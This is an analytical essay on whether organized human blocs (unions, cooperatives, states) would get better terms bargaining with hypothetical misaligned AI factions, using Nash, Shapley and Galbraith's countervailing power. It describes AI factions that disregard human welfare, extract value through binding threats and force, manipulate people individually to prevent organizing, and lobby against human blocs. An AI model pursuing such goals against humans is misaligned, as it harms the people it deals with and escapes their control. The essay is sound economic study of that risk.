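# Countervailing Power of Organized Humans Bargaining with AI Factions

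## AI factions, human blocs and how bargaining divides a gain

Countervailing power is the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's term for the check that organized buyers or sellers place on a powerful firm, as a union does when it bargains with the only large employer in town. The check comes from those who deal with the firm rather than from its competitors. Galbraith had human firms in mind, but in principle the same reasoning extends to a more speculative case, in which several AI systems pursue their own goals, compete with one another, and want things that humans hold. The question is whether humans would get better terms from such systems by organizing than by bargaining individually.

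### The parties

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its builders, or people in general, do not share. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a stricter definition, in which a misaligned superintelligence (a system far more able than the best humans) gives zero weight to human welfare. This definition does not require malice. In Thompson's example, the system's goal is to make paperclips, which require zinc that humans own. Designers might produce such a system by specifying the wrong goal, or the system might learn to behave well during training and act differently after release. Thompson also relies on the "instrumental convergence" thesis, which holds that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. The thesis matters here because a system that needed nothing beyond what it had would have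 no reason to bargain with anyone.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, represents alignment as a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight the AI puts on the human payoff relative to its own goal. Mohseni infers a system's preferences from what it reliably does. This is enough for a theory of bargaining and does not require assuming that the AI has an inner life.

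There could be several misaligned systems because there are several developers. Thompson points to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have both said they plan to build AI as capable as humans at any task, and to the governments of the United States and China, which have a strong incentive to race. Systems that were built separately and went wrong separately would have no particular reason to share a goal, and two that needed the same zinc would compete for it. The assumption that there will be several rival systems is fairly fragile, though. Thompson allows that superintelligences might collude, or that one might outgrow the rest, and Mohseni treats the AI side as a single party for most of the analysis.

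An AI faction is an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that pursues its own goals, controls resources and competes with other such groups. No AI faction exists today. Companies own the AI systems now in use, so the results of organized people's dealings with those companies are evidence about human-run firms and only an analogy for AI factions.

A human bloc is a group of humans that bargains as one party. It can be a union, a cooperative, a profession, a state or an alliance of states. A group whose members each sell separately is not a bloc, however large it is.

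An AI faction wants something that humans hold, such as labour, land or electricity. When would the holders get better terms as a bloc than separately, and what must the bloc hold for the difference to be worth having? The simplest justification for organizing comes from a result Mohseni proves. If an AI can buy an input from any of several identical human groups, the groups undercut one another, so each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. A coalition that controls the input jointly avoids this. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect unions to lose leverage once AI can do the work instead. A coalition can gain leverage by withholding something only if a faction needs it.

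A few searches found no published work that applies Galbraith's term to bargaining with AI factions. Mohseni's paper comes closest in substance, and it describes earlier work on human–AI bargaining as mostly concerned with whether the two sides will fight. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that the people who produce information should bargain jointly, but with today's AI builders rather than AI factions. The argument therefore has to draw on the economics of bargaining and the debate about misaligned AI, two literatures that have had little contact.

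### Dividing a gain of 12

In economics, the surplus from an agreement is the total amount the parties gain by making it. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house whose owner would sell for £50,000 or more and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. A sale creates a surplus of £20,000, and the price determines how the two divide it.

Suppose a human bloc owns an asset, say a site with a large power connection, that is worth 12 units to a faction and nothing to the bloc. The disagreement point, which is what each side has without a deal, is 0 for both. The surplus is 12, and any price between 0 and 12 leaves both sides better off than no deal.

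The standard answer to which price they will settle on comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, named negotiation between an employer and a union, and trade between two states, as cases of the problem. Write uF and uH for what the faction and the humans get from a deal, and dF and dH for what they have without one. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes

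(uF − dF)(uH − dH).

At a price of p, the faction gains 12 − p and the bloc gains p, so the product of their gains is p(12 − p). This product is 20 at a price of 2 and peaks at 36 at a price of 6, where each side gains 6. More generally, when the parties can pay each other in something both value at the same rate, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus.

Nash derived the product rule from conditions that seem hard to reject. The parties never settle on a deal when another would be better for both. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally. If some of the possible deals disappear but the one they would have chosen remains, they still choose it. The first two conditions are enough in the 12-unit example, because the possible deals form a symmetrical triangle and 6–6 is the only deal with equal gains that wastes nothing. Asymmetrical cases also need the third.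 Nash rescales each side's units so that the deal with the highest product becomes (1, 1), shows that no available deal then has gains adding up to more than 2, and encloses all the deals in a symmetrical square. By the first two conditions, the solution for the square must be (1, 1), and by the third, removing the extra deals cannot change it.

The equal split depends on a common currency. In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack can swap a book, a knife and other goods but have no money. The solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, each in his own private units, so the two gains can't be compared. The 12-unit example assumes that humans and a faction share a currency, such as money, energy or computing time, but they might not.

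Nash also assumed that both sides are highly rational, know each other's preferences fully, and are equally skilled at bargaining. Equal skill would be a poor assumption if one side were a superintelligence. The usual fix is to weight the two gains, so that the deal maximizes (uF − dF)^w (uH − dH)^(1 − w), with w between 0 and 1. In the example, the faction then gets 12w, so a weight of three quarters gives it 9 and leaves the bloc 3. Mohseni's model uses this weighted version.

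Choosing the bargaining weight by hand doesn't explain why a gain is divided as it is, so later work looked for where the weight comes from. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes the model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which two parties take turns making offers and each prefers to get its share sooner. Under fairly mild conditions, only one outcome doesn't rely on empty threats from either side, and the parties agree to it immediately. As the time between offers shrinks, the split comes to depend on how heavily each side discounts the future, and the more patient side gets more. Two equally patient parties split the surplus equally, but if the bloc discounts at three times the faction's rate, the faction gets 9 of the 12.

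*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) linked this haggling to Nash's formula. The outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that talks collapse, provided that the modeller chooses the right disagreement point.

### Walking away

What a party gets while a dispute lasts is different from its outside option, which is the best it can get by leaving the negotiation. For the bloc, the outside option might be another buyer. For a faction, it might be another seller, or taking the asset by force. Muthoo gives the example of a married couple in a dispute. Divorce is their outside option, while staying married without much cooperation is what they have during the dispute.

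Under the rule in Binmore and colleagues' 1989 paper, an outside option has no effect unless it is worth more than what the party would get by bargaining. If it is, the party gets exactly the value of its outside option and the other side keeps the rest. Suppose a second buyer offers the bloc 4 for its site. The faction knows the bloc would not give up 6 to take 4, so the price stays at 6. If the second buyer offers 8, the price rises to 8 and the faction keeps 4.

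The rule also applies to the faction. If it could build a substitute for the site at a cost of 9, leaving would net it 3, so the price stays at 6. If it could build the substitute for 2, leaving would net it 10, so the price falls to 2. A cheap enough substitute therefore limits what the bloc can charge, however much the site is worth to the faction.

If the bloc instead earns 4 from the site for as long as the talks are stuck, dH is 4, the surplus is 8, and the bloc gets 4 plus half of 8, which is 8. The 4 units raise what the bloc gets by 2 when it receives them during the stalemate, but by nothing when it has to leave to get them. Many models of wage bargaining set the disagreement point at the value of leaving, which overstates what a mediocre alternative is worth.

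The floor-or-nothing rule depends on the bargaining procedure. It describes talks, like those in a bazaar, in which a party hears an offer before it can leave. Avner Shaked studied a version closer to telephone trading, in which a party can make an offer and quit as soon as the other side refuses it. That version has several equilibria, and in some of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer works. Automated negotiators that close deals in milliseconds could plausibly resemble telephone traders more than bazaar traders, which would make the rule less dependable.

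### What makes a party strong

Suppose that, without the site, the faction's operations stall and it loses 6, while the bloc loses nothing. The surplus is now 18, since agreeing also spares the faction its loss, and each side gains 9 over its disagreement payoff, which makes the price 9. If instead the bloc loses 6 and the faction nothing, the price is 3. Neither price depends on how rich, numerous or clever the parties are, so a faction with a thousand times the bloc's wealth would still pay 9 in the first case. A party is strong when it would lose little from a breakdown and the other side would lose a lot.

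Wealth, size and intelligence matter when they change how well a side can bear delay. Muthoo gives examples from industrial disputes, where a union with a large strike fund can hold out longer, and so can a firm with a full warehouse. Before taking on the miners' union, Margaret Thatcher's government got Britain's Coal Board to build up a year's worth of coal. Wealth helps in the same way.

In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares nothing for humans will leave them at most a share of resources equal to the fraction of its output that depends on them. An AI that could produce nine tenths of its output alone would give up no more than a tenth. The AI's capability doesn't directly affect this limit, because greater capability raises what it gains from cooperating and what it can do alone in the same proportion. But capability matters indirectly, because Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI will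 also need humans less and have more of the advantages that the weight w represents, such as speed and patience.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan. In Thompson's model, this patience benefits humans, because a patient superintelligence takes a little every year while an impatient one would take everything immediately. In bargaining over a price, however, the same patience gets the superintelligence a larger share of the gain.

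A party that fears a breakdown also gets less. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) derives the equal split from a model in which each side chooses how tough to be and toughness raises the risk that the talks collapse. In that model, the more risk-averse side gets less. Nash's formula gives the same result. If the bloc values a payment of p at only the square root of p, so that the first few units matter most, the product peaks at a price of 4 and the faction keeps 8. People bargaining over their livelihoods would probably value payments this way.

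The analysis so far leaves out threats. Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other without the other's consent, but a faction need not respect that limit. Nash's 1953 extension lets each side first commit itself to a threat, and the threats then set the disagreement point. Suppose that the faction can bind itself to do 14 units of damage if the bloc refuses. The surplus becomes 26, each side gains 13 over its disagreement payoff, and the price becomes −1, so the bloc hands over the site and also pays 1 unit. This result depends on the threat being binding. Binmore and colleagues share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that such commitments are easy to make, and a bloc can dismiss a threat that the faction would not want to carry out.

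Still, the example shows why Mohseni separates the disagreement point from what humans had before AI. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, which can be worse. Both sides can therefore accept a peaceful deal that leaves humans worse off than if they had never met the AI. This can happen even when a bloc gets better terms than its members would have got separately.

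## Galbraith's theory of countervailing power and its critics

Galbraith set out his theory in *American Capitalism* (1952) to explain why Americans did not seem to be living under the control of the few very large corporations that produced much of what they bought. Standard economics implied that these corporations could set prices and wages almost as a monopoly would. *The Essential Galbraith* (2001) reprints the chapter containing his explanation.

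Economists had looked only to a firm's competitors for restraint on its power. A textile mill that overcharged would lose customers to other mills, and an employer who paid less than the going wage would lose workers to other employers. This restraint weakens when a few firms dominate an industry and tacitly agree not to undercut one another. Galbraith argued that the firms' customers or suppliers then restrain them instead, through what he called countervailing power.

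He also made a bolder claim, that power on one side of a market tends to produce power on the other: "The first begets the second." A firm with market power gives the people who deal with it a reason to defend themselves, and its monopoly profits give them something to win. Ordinary competition theory holds that high profits attract new competitors, and Galbraith added that they also attract organized customers and suppliers. He considered this tendency the vital part of the theory, since a check that appeared only by luck would be little use as a regulator.

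### Steelworkers, chain stores and cooperatives

His clearest case was the labour market. Around 1900, a customer who thought a steel mill charged too much could buy from another mill or do without steel, but a steelworker usually couldn't move and needed a job. As late as the early 1920s, steelworkers worked a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour shift every fortnight. Galbraith attributed the rise of the United Steelworkers more to the companies' power than to the skill of the union's organizers, because that power had made a union necessary and the profits that came with it made one worth having.

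Galbraith supported his theory by comparing industries. Strong unions faced strong corporations in cars, steel, rubber and electrical goods. Unions were weaker in textiles, shoes and lumber, where many smaller firms competed. American agriculture had no significant union, because a typical farmer had neither power over farmhands nor monopoly profits to share with them. In California, where large farmers did have such power, farm workers kept trying to organize.

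The comparison is suggestive but loose. Galbraith gave no figures, and he conceded that the unions in clothing and coal mining had a different origin. Employers in those industries were too weak to keep prices stable, so the unions did it for them. Unions could therefore form against both strong and weak employers. The Californian example also supports him only partly, since it shows repeated attempts to organize rather than successful bargaining.

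Retailing was his other main case. Opening a shop is easy, so a large chain has to keep its prices low to hold on to its customers, which gives it a strong reason to resist a manufacturer's high prices. The chains could do this in three ways. They could make the goods themselves, as Sears and the food chains often did. They could give all their business to one manufacturer in return for a lower price. Most often, they kept the manufacturer unsure whether the next order would come. Manufacturers planned their production, and sometimes their investment, around their largest customers, so losing one was expensive. Kirkwood (2012), in *Powerful Buyers and Merger Enforcement*, illustrates the scale with figures published in 2007, when Wal-Mart accounted for 28 percent of Playtex's sales and 25 percent of Clorox's.

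Where no chain store bargained with suppliers for them, buyers sometimes formed cooperatives. Scandinavian shoppers used them to bargain with cartels, and American farmers used them to buy supplies. Galbraith thought American shoppers had few cooperatives only because chain stores had already captured the gains. A human bloc bargaining with AI factions could similarly be a cooperative of households, or a state that buys AI services for its citizens.

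The three weapons would probably work unevenly against a faction. Suppose a bloc of hospitals buys diagnostic services from one. The bloc could threaten to provide the service itself, by employing human diagnosticians or running its own AI system, but the threat would be credible only while it had the people or machines to carry it out. Giving one faction all the business would be easier, and a faction that wanted a guaranteed income might accept a lower price in return. Uncertainty would be the hardest to maintain. A buyer for Sears could keep a manufacturer unsure of Sears's plans, but a faction that was good at predicting people might know whether the hospitals would leave before they knew themselves.

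### Where the check fails

Galbraith described several conditions under which countervailing power does not develop or stops working. One is that the other side earns no more than it would under competition. A chain store cannot force down the price of a manufacturer in that position.

A powerful AI faction would presumably be rich, but its wealth alone would not let humans claim a share. Steelworkers could claim a share of steel companies' profits because those profits stopped when the workers stopped working. Humans should therefore be able to bargain for a share of a faction's gains only if some of those gains would disappear when humans withdrew, as Mohseni's upper limit on the human share implies. Competition among factions could also leave a union with little to add. If many factions bid hard against one another for human labour, wages would already be close to what the labour was worth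 to them.

People also need some minimum capacity to organize. Galbraith's example of failure was house-building, in which thousands of small builders bought materials in small quantities at high prices from powerful suppliers. He doubted that more competition among the builders would have made houses much cheaper, because the builders would still have been weak against those suppliers. People who dealt with an AI faction one at a time through an app would be in much the same position. The faction's hostility would not necessarily stop them from organizing, since American unions formed despite implacable hostility from employers and often from the surrounding community. But a faction might be able to hold a separate, persuasive conversation with every person, which no steel company could do with its workers.

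Countervailing power also depends on demand. Galbraith thought that buyers lose it entirely during an inflationary boom, because a supplier with a queue of customers loses nothing when one of them leaves. Workers, by contrast, benefit from strong demand, which lets even unorganized workers ask for more, while weak demand undermines even the strongest union. A boom in AI construction would therefore help a bloc that sold land or electricity to AI factions and hurt a bloc that bought AI services from them. A bloc that sold labour would face something like a permanent slump if machines could do the work just as well.

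Finally, a firm can remove the market in which the other side bargains. Car and oil companies avoided powerful retailers by controlling distribution all the way to the consumer, and some other manufacturers sold through small dealers who depended on them. Of the limits Galbraith identified, this is probably the most serious for a human bloc. A faction could build its own power plants, staff its factories with robots and sell through its own outlets. Each of these steps, if cheap enough, would leave humans with one less thing to bargain over.

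### Whether the check arises by itself

If power reliably produced a counterweight, people could expect human blocs to form as AI factions grew stronger, without anyone planning for it. The lawyer Adolf Berle, who admired *American Capitalism*, questioned in a 1953 review whether power necessarily produced countervailing power. Chirat (2021), in *When Berle and Galbraith brought political economy back to life*, reports that Berle found this claim the least satisfactory part of the book and that many other commentators dismissed it. Chirat also notes the irony that Galbraith's automatic balance resembles the invisible hand of the competitive markets it was meant to replace.

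Galbraith complained that critics were using the exceptions to deny that countervailing power existed at all, and said one could likewise deny that competition existed by finding a single monopoly. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that countervailing power never occurs, but it is weaker support for his claim that people can rely on it "as a common rule". To support that claim, he would have needed to show how often countervailing power appears and how long it takes to do so.

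Judging by the steel industry, countervailing power can take a long time to develop. By Galbraith's own account, steel companies already had great power over their workers at the turn of the twentieth century and were still imposing the twelve-hour day more than twenty years later. A similar delay could do much more harm with an AI faction, because by the time a bloc formed, the faction might no longer need what the bloc's members held.

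Later history also fits the claim poorly. Mother Jones (2006) described a decline in workers' bargaining power in the era of globalization. *Countervailing Power* (Alexander 2020), a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, describes a US economy with highly concentrated markets and extreme imbalances in bargaining leverage. These are broad descriptions rather than measurements, but such imbalances should not have lasted if they reliably corrected themselves. Galbraith wrote in his 2001 introduction to the chapter that he had perhaps carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

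The law also affects whether a bloc can form. Separate sellers who agree to hold out for a higher price have usually formed a cartel. Alexander explains that American unions and farm cooperatives have exemptions from antitrust law because lawmakers put the living standards of workers and family farmers ahead of competition. The law has treated large buyers less consistently. The grocery chain A&P was one of Galbraith's examples, but the US government sued it. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2004), the first case established that A&P had broken the law by obtaining wholesale discounts that other buyers could not get. The Robinson-Patman Act of the 1930s was intended to stop suppliers from giving selected buyers better terms. A human bloc might need an exemption before it could bargain with AI factions, and a faction with any influence over legislators would have a reason to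 oppose that exemption.

Bargaining with AI factions raises a further problem that Galbraith's cases do not. In the steel industry, the need for a union and the reward for forming one came from the same source. A company that dominated the labour market could hold wages down and earn more, so a union had more to win back, and the company still needed its workers. A faction, by contrast, might become more powerful by learning to do without people. People would then need more protection, but the reward for organizing, which Mohseni's limit caps, would shrink. The incentive to organize would be strongest early on, when factions still depended on human inputs and people might see little to fear from them.

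### Who receives the gain

Galbraith believed that chain stores bargained on the consumer's behalf because competition would force them to pass on the lower prices they obtained. The economist George Stigler (1954), in *The Economist Plays with Blocs*, objected that Galbraith had not explained why a strong buyer facing a strong seller would eliminate monopoly profits rather than take a share of them. The dispute became fairly personal. Freedman (1998), in *Countervailing Egos*, quotes Galbraith's suggestion that the deeper cause of Stigler's sorrow might be that hardly anyone read him, but this does not answer Stigler's objection.

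Suppose that an AI faction can make a medicine at no cost and that the number of doses patients buy is 12 minus the price. The faction sells through many human clinics, which compete so hard that they charge patients only what they pay the faction. The faction earns the most by charging 6, which sells 6 doses and brings in 36. Patients gain 18 in total, the difference between the most they would have paid for those doses and what they did pay.

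Now the clinics form a bloc, which becomes the only seller to patients. The bloc and the faction can still earn at most 36 together, and they still earn it by charging patients 6. If they split the money equally, the clinics gain 18 and the faction loses 18. The clinics have countervailed the faction's power, but patients pay the same price and buy the same number of doses.

Alexander expects the public to be charged a monopoly price whenever a single seller faces a single buyer who resells the product, because the two will see that they both profit from it and they don't need an explicit agreement to do it. Something similar may happen with unions. Chirat notes that Galbraith later explained inflation partly by a loop in which wage and price increases feed each other, and in that case everyone who buys the product helps to pay for the workers' gains.

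The result is different if the patients are the bloc. All 12 doses are worth something to them, 72 in total. If the patients buy all 12 for a single payment and the two sides split the gain equally, each side gets 36. The patients pay the faction the same total as before for twice as many doses, and their gain doubles from 18 to 36. The extra gain comes from doses that the monopoly price had kept off the market. Alexander accepts that bargaining between two monopolies can benefit consumers when consumers are one of the parties, but she adds that consumers almost never act as a unit, with the notable exception of the federal government acting for them. Among human blocs, a state has an advantage over a trade association because it includes more of the people affected by the deal.

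Later economists modeled the intermediate cases, in which buyers bargain jointly or become fewer but still compete for customers. Von Ungern-Sternberg (1996) found that a fall in the number of retailers lowered consumer prices only if retailers competed perfectly, and not if a few retailers each chose how much to sell. Dobson and Waterson (1997) modeled a monopoly supplier negotiating with retailers that competed on price and offered somewhat different services, and found that consumers gained only when shoppers saw the retailers as very close substitutes. Chen (2003) studied a dominant retailer and also found that consumers benefited only if retailing remained competitive. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, concludes from these three models that stronger buyers can even raise consumer prices.

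The form of the discount also matters. If a strong retailer negotiates a lower price per item, it earns more on every extra sale and may cut its own price to sell more. If it negotiates a smaller fixed fee, an extra sale earns it no more than before, so it has no new reason to cut prices. A single payment from a faction to a bloc would work like the smaller fixed fee, making the bloc's members richer without changing what anyone else paid.

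Economists disagree about how often outsiders benefit. *The Welfare Consequences of the Exercise of Buyer Power* (Dobson, Waterson and Chu, 1998), a study for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, concluded that buyer power probably helps consumers only if something forces buyers to pass on their gains. Alexander is more pessimistic, relying on a 2019 study by Dranove, Rothman and Toniatti. They found that a merger of intermediaries lowers consumer prices only if the suppliers are concentrated, the intermediaries' own market is highly competitive and the merging firms are not close competitors, and they thought few markets would meet all three conditions. Kirkwood holds that strong buyers often lower prices for consumers, but he cites models in which this depends on the buyer having no monopoly over its own customers. The disagreement is therefore largely about how common such buyers are.

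Health insurance gives some evidence on this. An insurer buys hospital services on behalf of its customers, much as a chain store buys groceries. Alexander cites studies from 2010, 2011 and 2015 in which areas with more concentrated insurance markets tended to have lower hospital prices. The savings do not seem to have reached patients. The economist Leemore Dafny told a US Senate committee in 2015 that insurer mergers would tend to reduce payments to hospitals and doctors, but that consumers should still expect higher premiums. This pattern is what Stigler's objection would lead one to expect, though the hospital studies found correlations, so other differences between areas could explain part of it.

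A bargain can also affect outsiders by changing how the supplier treats its other customers. Galbraith thought that a supplier who gave in to its largest customer would often have to concede something to smaller ones, to avoid depending even more on the largest. Kirkwood describes a case in which other buyers hear of a discount and demand the same, until prices collapse across the industry. He also discusses the "waterbed effect", in which smaller buyers end up paying more when a large one gets a discount. A faction that had made a generous agreement with one union might therefore treat other workers better or worse, depending on whether it feared they would organize next.

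A bloc can also harm outsiders when it is selling. In the earlier example, the site was worth 12 to a faction and nothing to its owners, who got a price of 6. Suppose that nearby households use electricity from the site and would lose 8 if the faction took it. If the owners bargain alone, the price is still 6, and tougher bargaining would raise it without helping the households. If the households belonged to the bloc, the bloc would need at least 8 to agree, which leaves a surplus of 4 and makes the price 10. If the households stood to lose 14, the enlarged bloc would refuse to sell because the faction would pay at most 12, whereas the owners alone would still sell for 6.

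### Whether size gets better terms

We have so far assumed that a large buyer can at least improve its own terms. Alexander, who is sceptical of most other claims for countervailing power, says that large buyers reliably do so, but the evidence in Snyder's survey is more mixed.

Early studies compared many industries and typically found that suppliers earned lower profits where buyers were more concentrated, as Galbraith would have expected. But industries differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't show that strong buyers caused the lower profits. Later researchers compared buyers of different sizes within a single industry. Ellison and Snyder (2002) used wholesale prices of antibiotics in the United States, and Sorensen (2003) studied the discounts that insurers negotiated with hospitals in Connecticut after the state deregulated hospital prices. In both cases, large buyers got discounts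 for their size from competing suppliers but not from a monopoly supplier.

A likely reason is that size helps a buyer only if the buyer can go elsewhere. A chain with a thousand drugstores can't easily refuse to stock the only drug that treats an infection, but if there are two similar drugs, it can threaten to drop one. Large buyers may also make it harder for suppliers to collude. A bloc that faced a single AI faction might therefore gain little from its size unless its members could do without what the faction sold.

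In some theories, size helps a buyer even against a monopoly. Snyder describes models in which a large buyer can more credibly threaten to make the product itself, or in which the supplier would struggle to resell such a large order to anyone else. In another group of models, a large buyer gets a lower price if each additional unit sold adds less to the total gain than the one before. Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2007) tested this in a laboratory experiment, and large buyers got discounts only when the gains diminished in this way. Whether a bloc gets better terms therefore depends on the economics of what it buys or sells. In Gaudin's model in *Vertical Bargaining and Retail Competition* (2017), a more concentrated group of retailers may or may not negotiate lower prices, depending on how much of a change in their costs they pass on to shoppers.

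These results do not transfer directly to unions. The models that Snyder surveys mostly assume that small buyers already bargain for themselves, so a merger only replaces several negotiations with one. A steelworker in 1900 could not bargain alone. Alexander makes this point about any small party that deals with a monopolist, because the monopolist sets the terms. Organizing let steelworkers bargain for the first time, so their gain may have been much larger than a drugstore chain's discount. Many people facing an AI faction would probably be in the steelworkers' position. Others, such as states and the owners of large power stations, could bargain before they joined any bloc, so the evidence on large buyers is a closer guide for them.

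## When joining forces improves the terms and when it worsens them

Size helped buyers only under certain conditions in the studies Snyder surveyed. Joining forces can even leave people with worse terms than they would have got separately. The simplest example has one faction and two groups of people who each hold something the faction wants. Suppose for now that the faction can't take anything by force, everyone knows what each deal is worth, and all parties keep their agreements.

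### Substitutes and complements

Nash's formula splits a gain of 12 equally between two parties. A third party complicates the split, because the faction might deal with one group and leave the other out. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule that accounts for such partial deals. Suppose the parties enter a room one at a time in random order, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the amount that those in the room could gain together. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders. With only two parties, each arrives last half of the time and so gets half of the surplus, as in Nash's solution.

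Suppose running a data centre would be worth 12 to the faction, and groups A and B each own a power station. If either station could run the data centre alone, the stations are substitutes. If instead A owns the only power station and B the only supply of cooling water, the station and the water are complements, and the faction gains nothing until it has both. The three parties can join the deal in six orders, and in each order one party adds the whole 12 by joining.

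| Order of arrival | Who adds the 12 if either group suffices | Who adds the 12 if the faction needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Faction, A, B | A | B |
| Faction, B, A | B | A |
| A, faction, B | Faction | B |
| B, faction, A | Faction | A |
| A, B, faction | Faction | Faction |
| B, A, faction | Faction | Faction |

When the faction needs only one of the two groups, its arrival adds the 12 in four of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 8. Each group adds the 12 in one order and gets 2, for a combined 4. If the groups merge, the bloc and the faction split the 12 evenly, so the bloc gets 6.

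When the faction needs both groups, whichever party arrives last adds the full 12. Each of the three parties is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 4, and the two groups get 8 between them. If the groups merge, the bloc still gets 6, so they lose 2 and the faction gains 2.

Many pairs of groups would fall between these extremes. If the faction could gain x with either group alone and 12 with both, the two groups get a total of 8 − x/3 if they bargain separately and 6 if they merge. Merging therefore raises their total when x is more than 6, meaning that the second group to join adds less than the first. For example, merging raises their total from 5 to 6 when x is 9, but lowers it from 7 to 6 when x is 3.

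The 2 that each substitutable group gets is probably too high, since identical groups gain nothing in Mohseni's model. In *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*, Abreu and Manea (2024) study a seller who can threaten one buyer with a sale to another whom it would otherwise leave out. By doing this with several buyers in turn, the seller can take the whole gain from each. The same results hold for one buyer facing several sellers, which is the faction's position here. They also find that a seller with enough for everyone may profit from committing to leave one buyer out without specifying which one. A faction that could use both groups might likewise announce that it would deal with only one, making them rivals.

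Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend Nash's formula by requiring that no coalition get less than it could by itself. This also favours the faction. It could make 12 with either power station alone, so neither group gets anything. Where the faction needs both groups, no smaller coalition can make anything, and the formula gives each party 4, as the Shapley value does. The case for uniting substitutes is therefore stronger than under the Shapley value, since a bloc might raise their total from 0 to 6.

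### What decides whether a merger pays

Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, reached the same conclusion about unions. They modelled a firm that must reach agreements with two groups of workers, who first decide whether to organize jointly or separately. The workers form one union if the two kinds of labour are substitutes and two if they are complements. Horn and Wolinsky modelled the moves in the negotiation instead of averaging over orders of arrival, so the result doesn't depend on Shapley's rule.

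*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) gives a more general condition that also covers negotiations with more than three parties. The complementarity of two groups is the value they add jointly minus the sum of what each would add alone. Segal finds that merging is profitable when the other parties reduce this complementarity and unprofitable when they increase it.

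In the data centre example, A and B can produce nothing without the faction, so their complementarity starts at 0. If they are two interchangeable power stations, they add 12 together once the faction is present, but either would add 12 alone. Their complementarity therefore falls to 12 − 12 − 12 = −12, and merging pays. If they are the power station and the cooling water, they add 12 together and nothing alone, so the faction raises their complementarity to 12, and merging loses them money. In this three-party setting, the gain or loss from merging is always one sixth of the change in complementarity.

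Segal (2000), in an earlier version of the paper, explained the condition by supposing that one member of a merged pair always brings the other along. Suppose A now always brings B, and B never arrives without A. If the stations are substitutes, the merger changes the faction's share only in the order B, faction, A. The faction used to find B already there and collect the 12, but now no station is there until A arrives and collects the 12 for the bloc. If the stations are complements, the merger changes the faction's share only in the order A, faction, B. B used to arrive last and collect the 12, but now A has already brought B's water, so the faction collects the 12 when it arrives. Merging therefore helps the stations when they are substitutes, because they no longer compete with each other, and hurts them when they are complements, because they have one veto instead of two.

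A faction would have reason to encourage the kinds of organization that worsen humans' terms, by keeping interchangeable groups apart and welcoming a single bloc of indispensable ones. German employers seem to have had similar preferences. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, describe how German pilots, doctors and train drivers broke away to bargain separately. The train drivers fought Deutsche Bahn for almost a year to get their own agreement. In South Korea, an amendment to the labour law allowed several unions within one company from July 2011, and the Labor Relations Commission dealt with more than 600 resulting cases over the next fourteen months. Upmann and Müller calculate that firms earn less when they face two craft unions instead of one joint union, and they think this explains why employers opposed the breakaways so vehemently.

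Their model is less favourable to joint unions than Horn and Wolinsky's. When unions and firms bargain over the number of jobs as well as wages, a joint union leaves at least one group worse off than it would have been alone, whether or not the two kinds of labour are complements. One reason is that a joint union recognizes that higher wages for one group leave the firm less to offer the other, so it asks for less. But the model assumes that production needs some minimum amount of each kind of labour, which gives every group something close to a veto even before they join forces. This probably accounts for part of the result, so the result is a weak guide for workers whom a firm could replace entirely.

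### The joint-bargaining paradox

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi pointed out the joint-bargaining paradox, that a person can do worse bargaining in a group than alone. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, show that forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nobody gains unless everybody agrees, but can be profitable in other situations. The case of the power station and the cooling water is pure bargaining, while the case of interchangeable stations is not.

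Fear of a breakdown doesn't remove the paradox. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai takes one player who values money at face value and two who value it at its square root. Nash's formula divides 12 among them as 6, 3 and 3. If the two cautious players send one representative with the same preferences, they get 4 in total instead of 6.

The usual explanation for why merging can worsen the terms is that the merged players make fewer proposals. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) attributes this explanation to Chae and Heidhues. If three parties are equally likely to make the next proposal, any two of them make two thirds of the proposals between them. If those two merge, they make only half.

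Vidal-Puga therefore designed a procedure in which members keep their own right to make proposals. Each coalition first agrees on a proposal, which a randomly chosen member drafts. One coalition's proposal then goes to the others, and a coalition of two is twice as likely as a lone party to have its proposal chosen. Vidal-Puga applied this to a three-person example in which two members have different information. Each of the two expects 1.135 when they bargain separately. Merging lowers this to 1.125 if they count as one voice and raises it to 1.167 if they keep both voices.

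For the data centre, Vidal-Puga's formula gives a bloc with two voices 8 of the 12, whether the groups are substitutes or complements. In both cases, the bloc would do at least as well as separate groups. But it would be difficult to get the faction to accept this procedure. If the number of voices settled the terms, a bloc of a thousand members would take nearly everything, and a faction could respond by running a thousand copies of its own negotiator. Vidal-Puga accepts a mild version of this implication, that a member who contributes nothing might still add to the coalition's power. A bloc could keep several voices in a more modest way if its members coordinated but each stayed free to refuse. Imai reports an earlier model, developed with Watanabe, in which forming coalitions did not change how players divided a dollar as long as members could still act individually.

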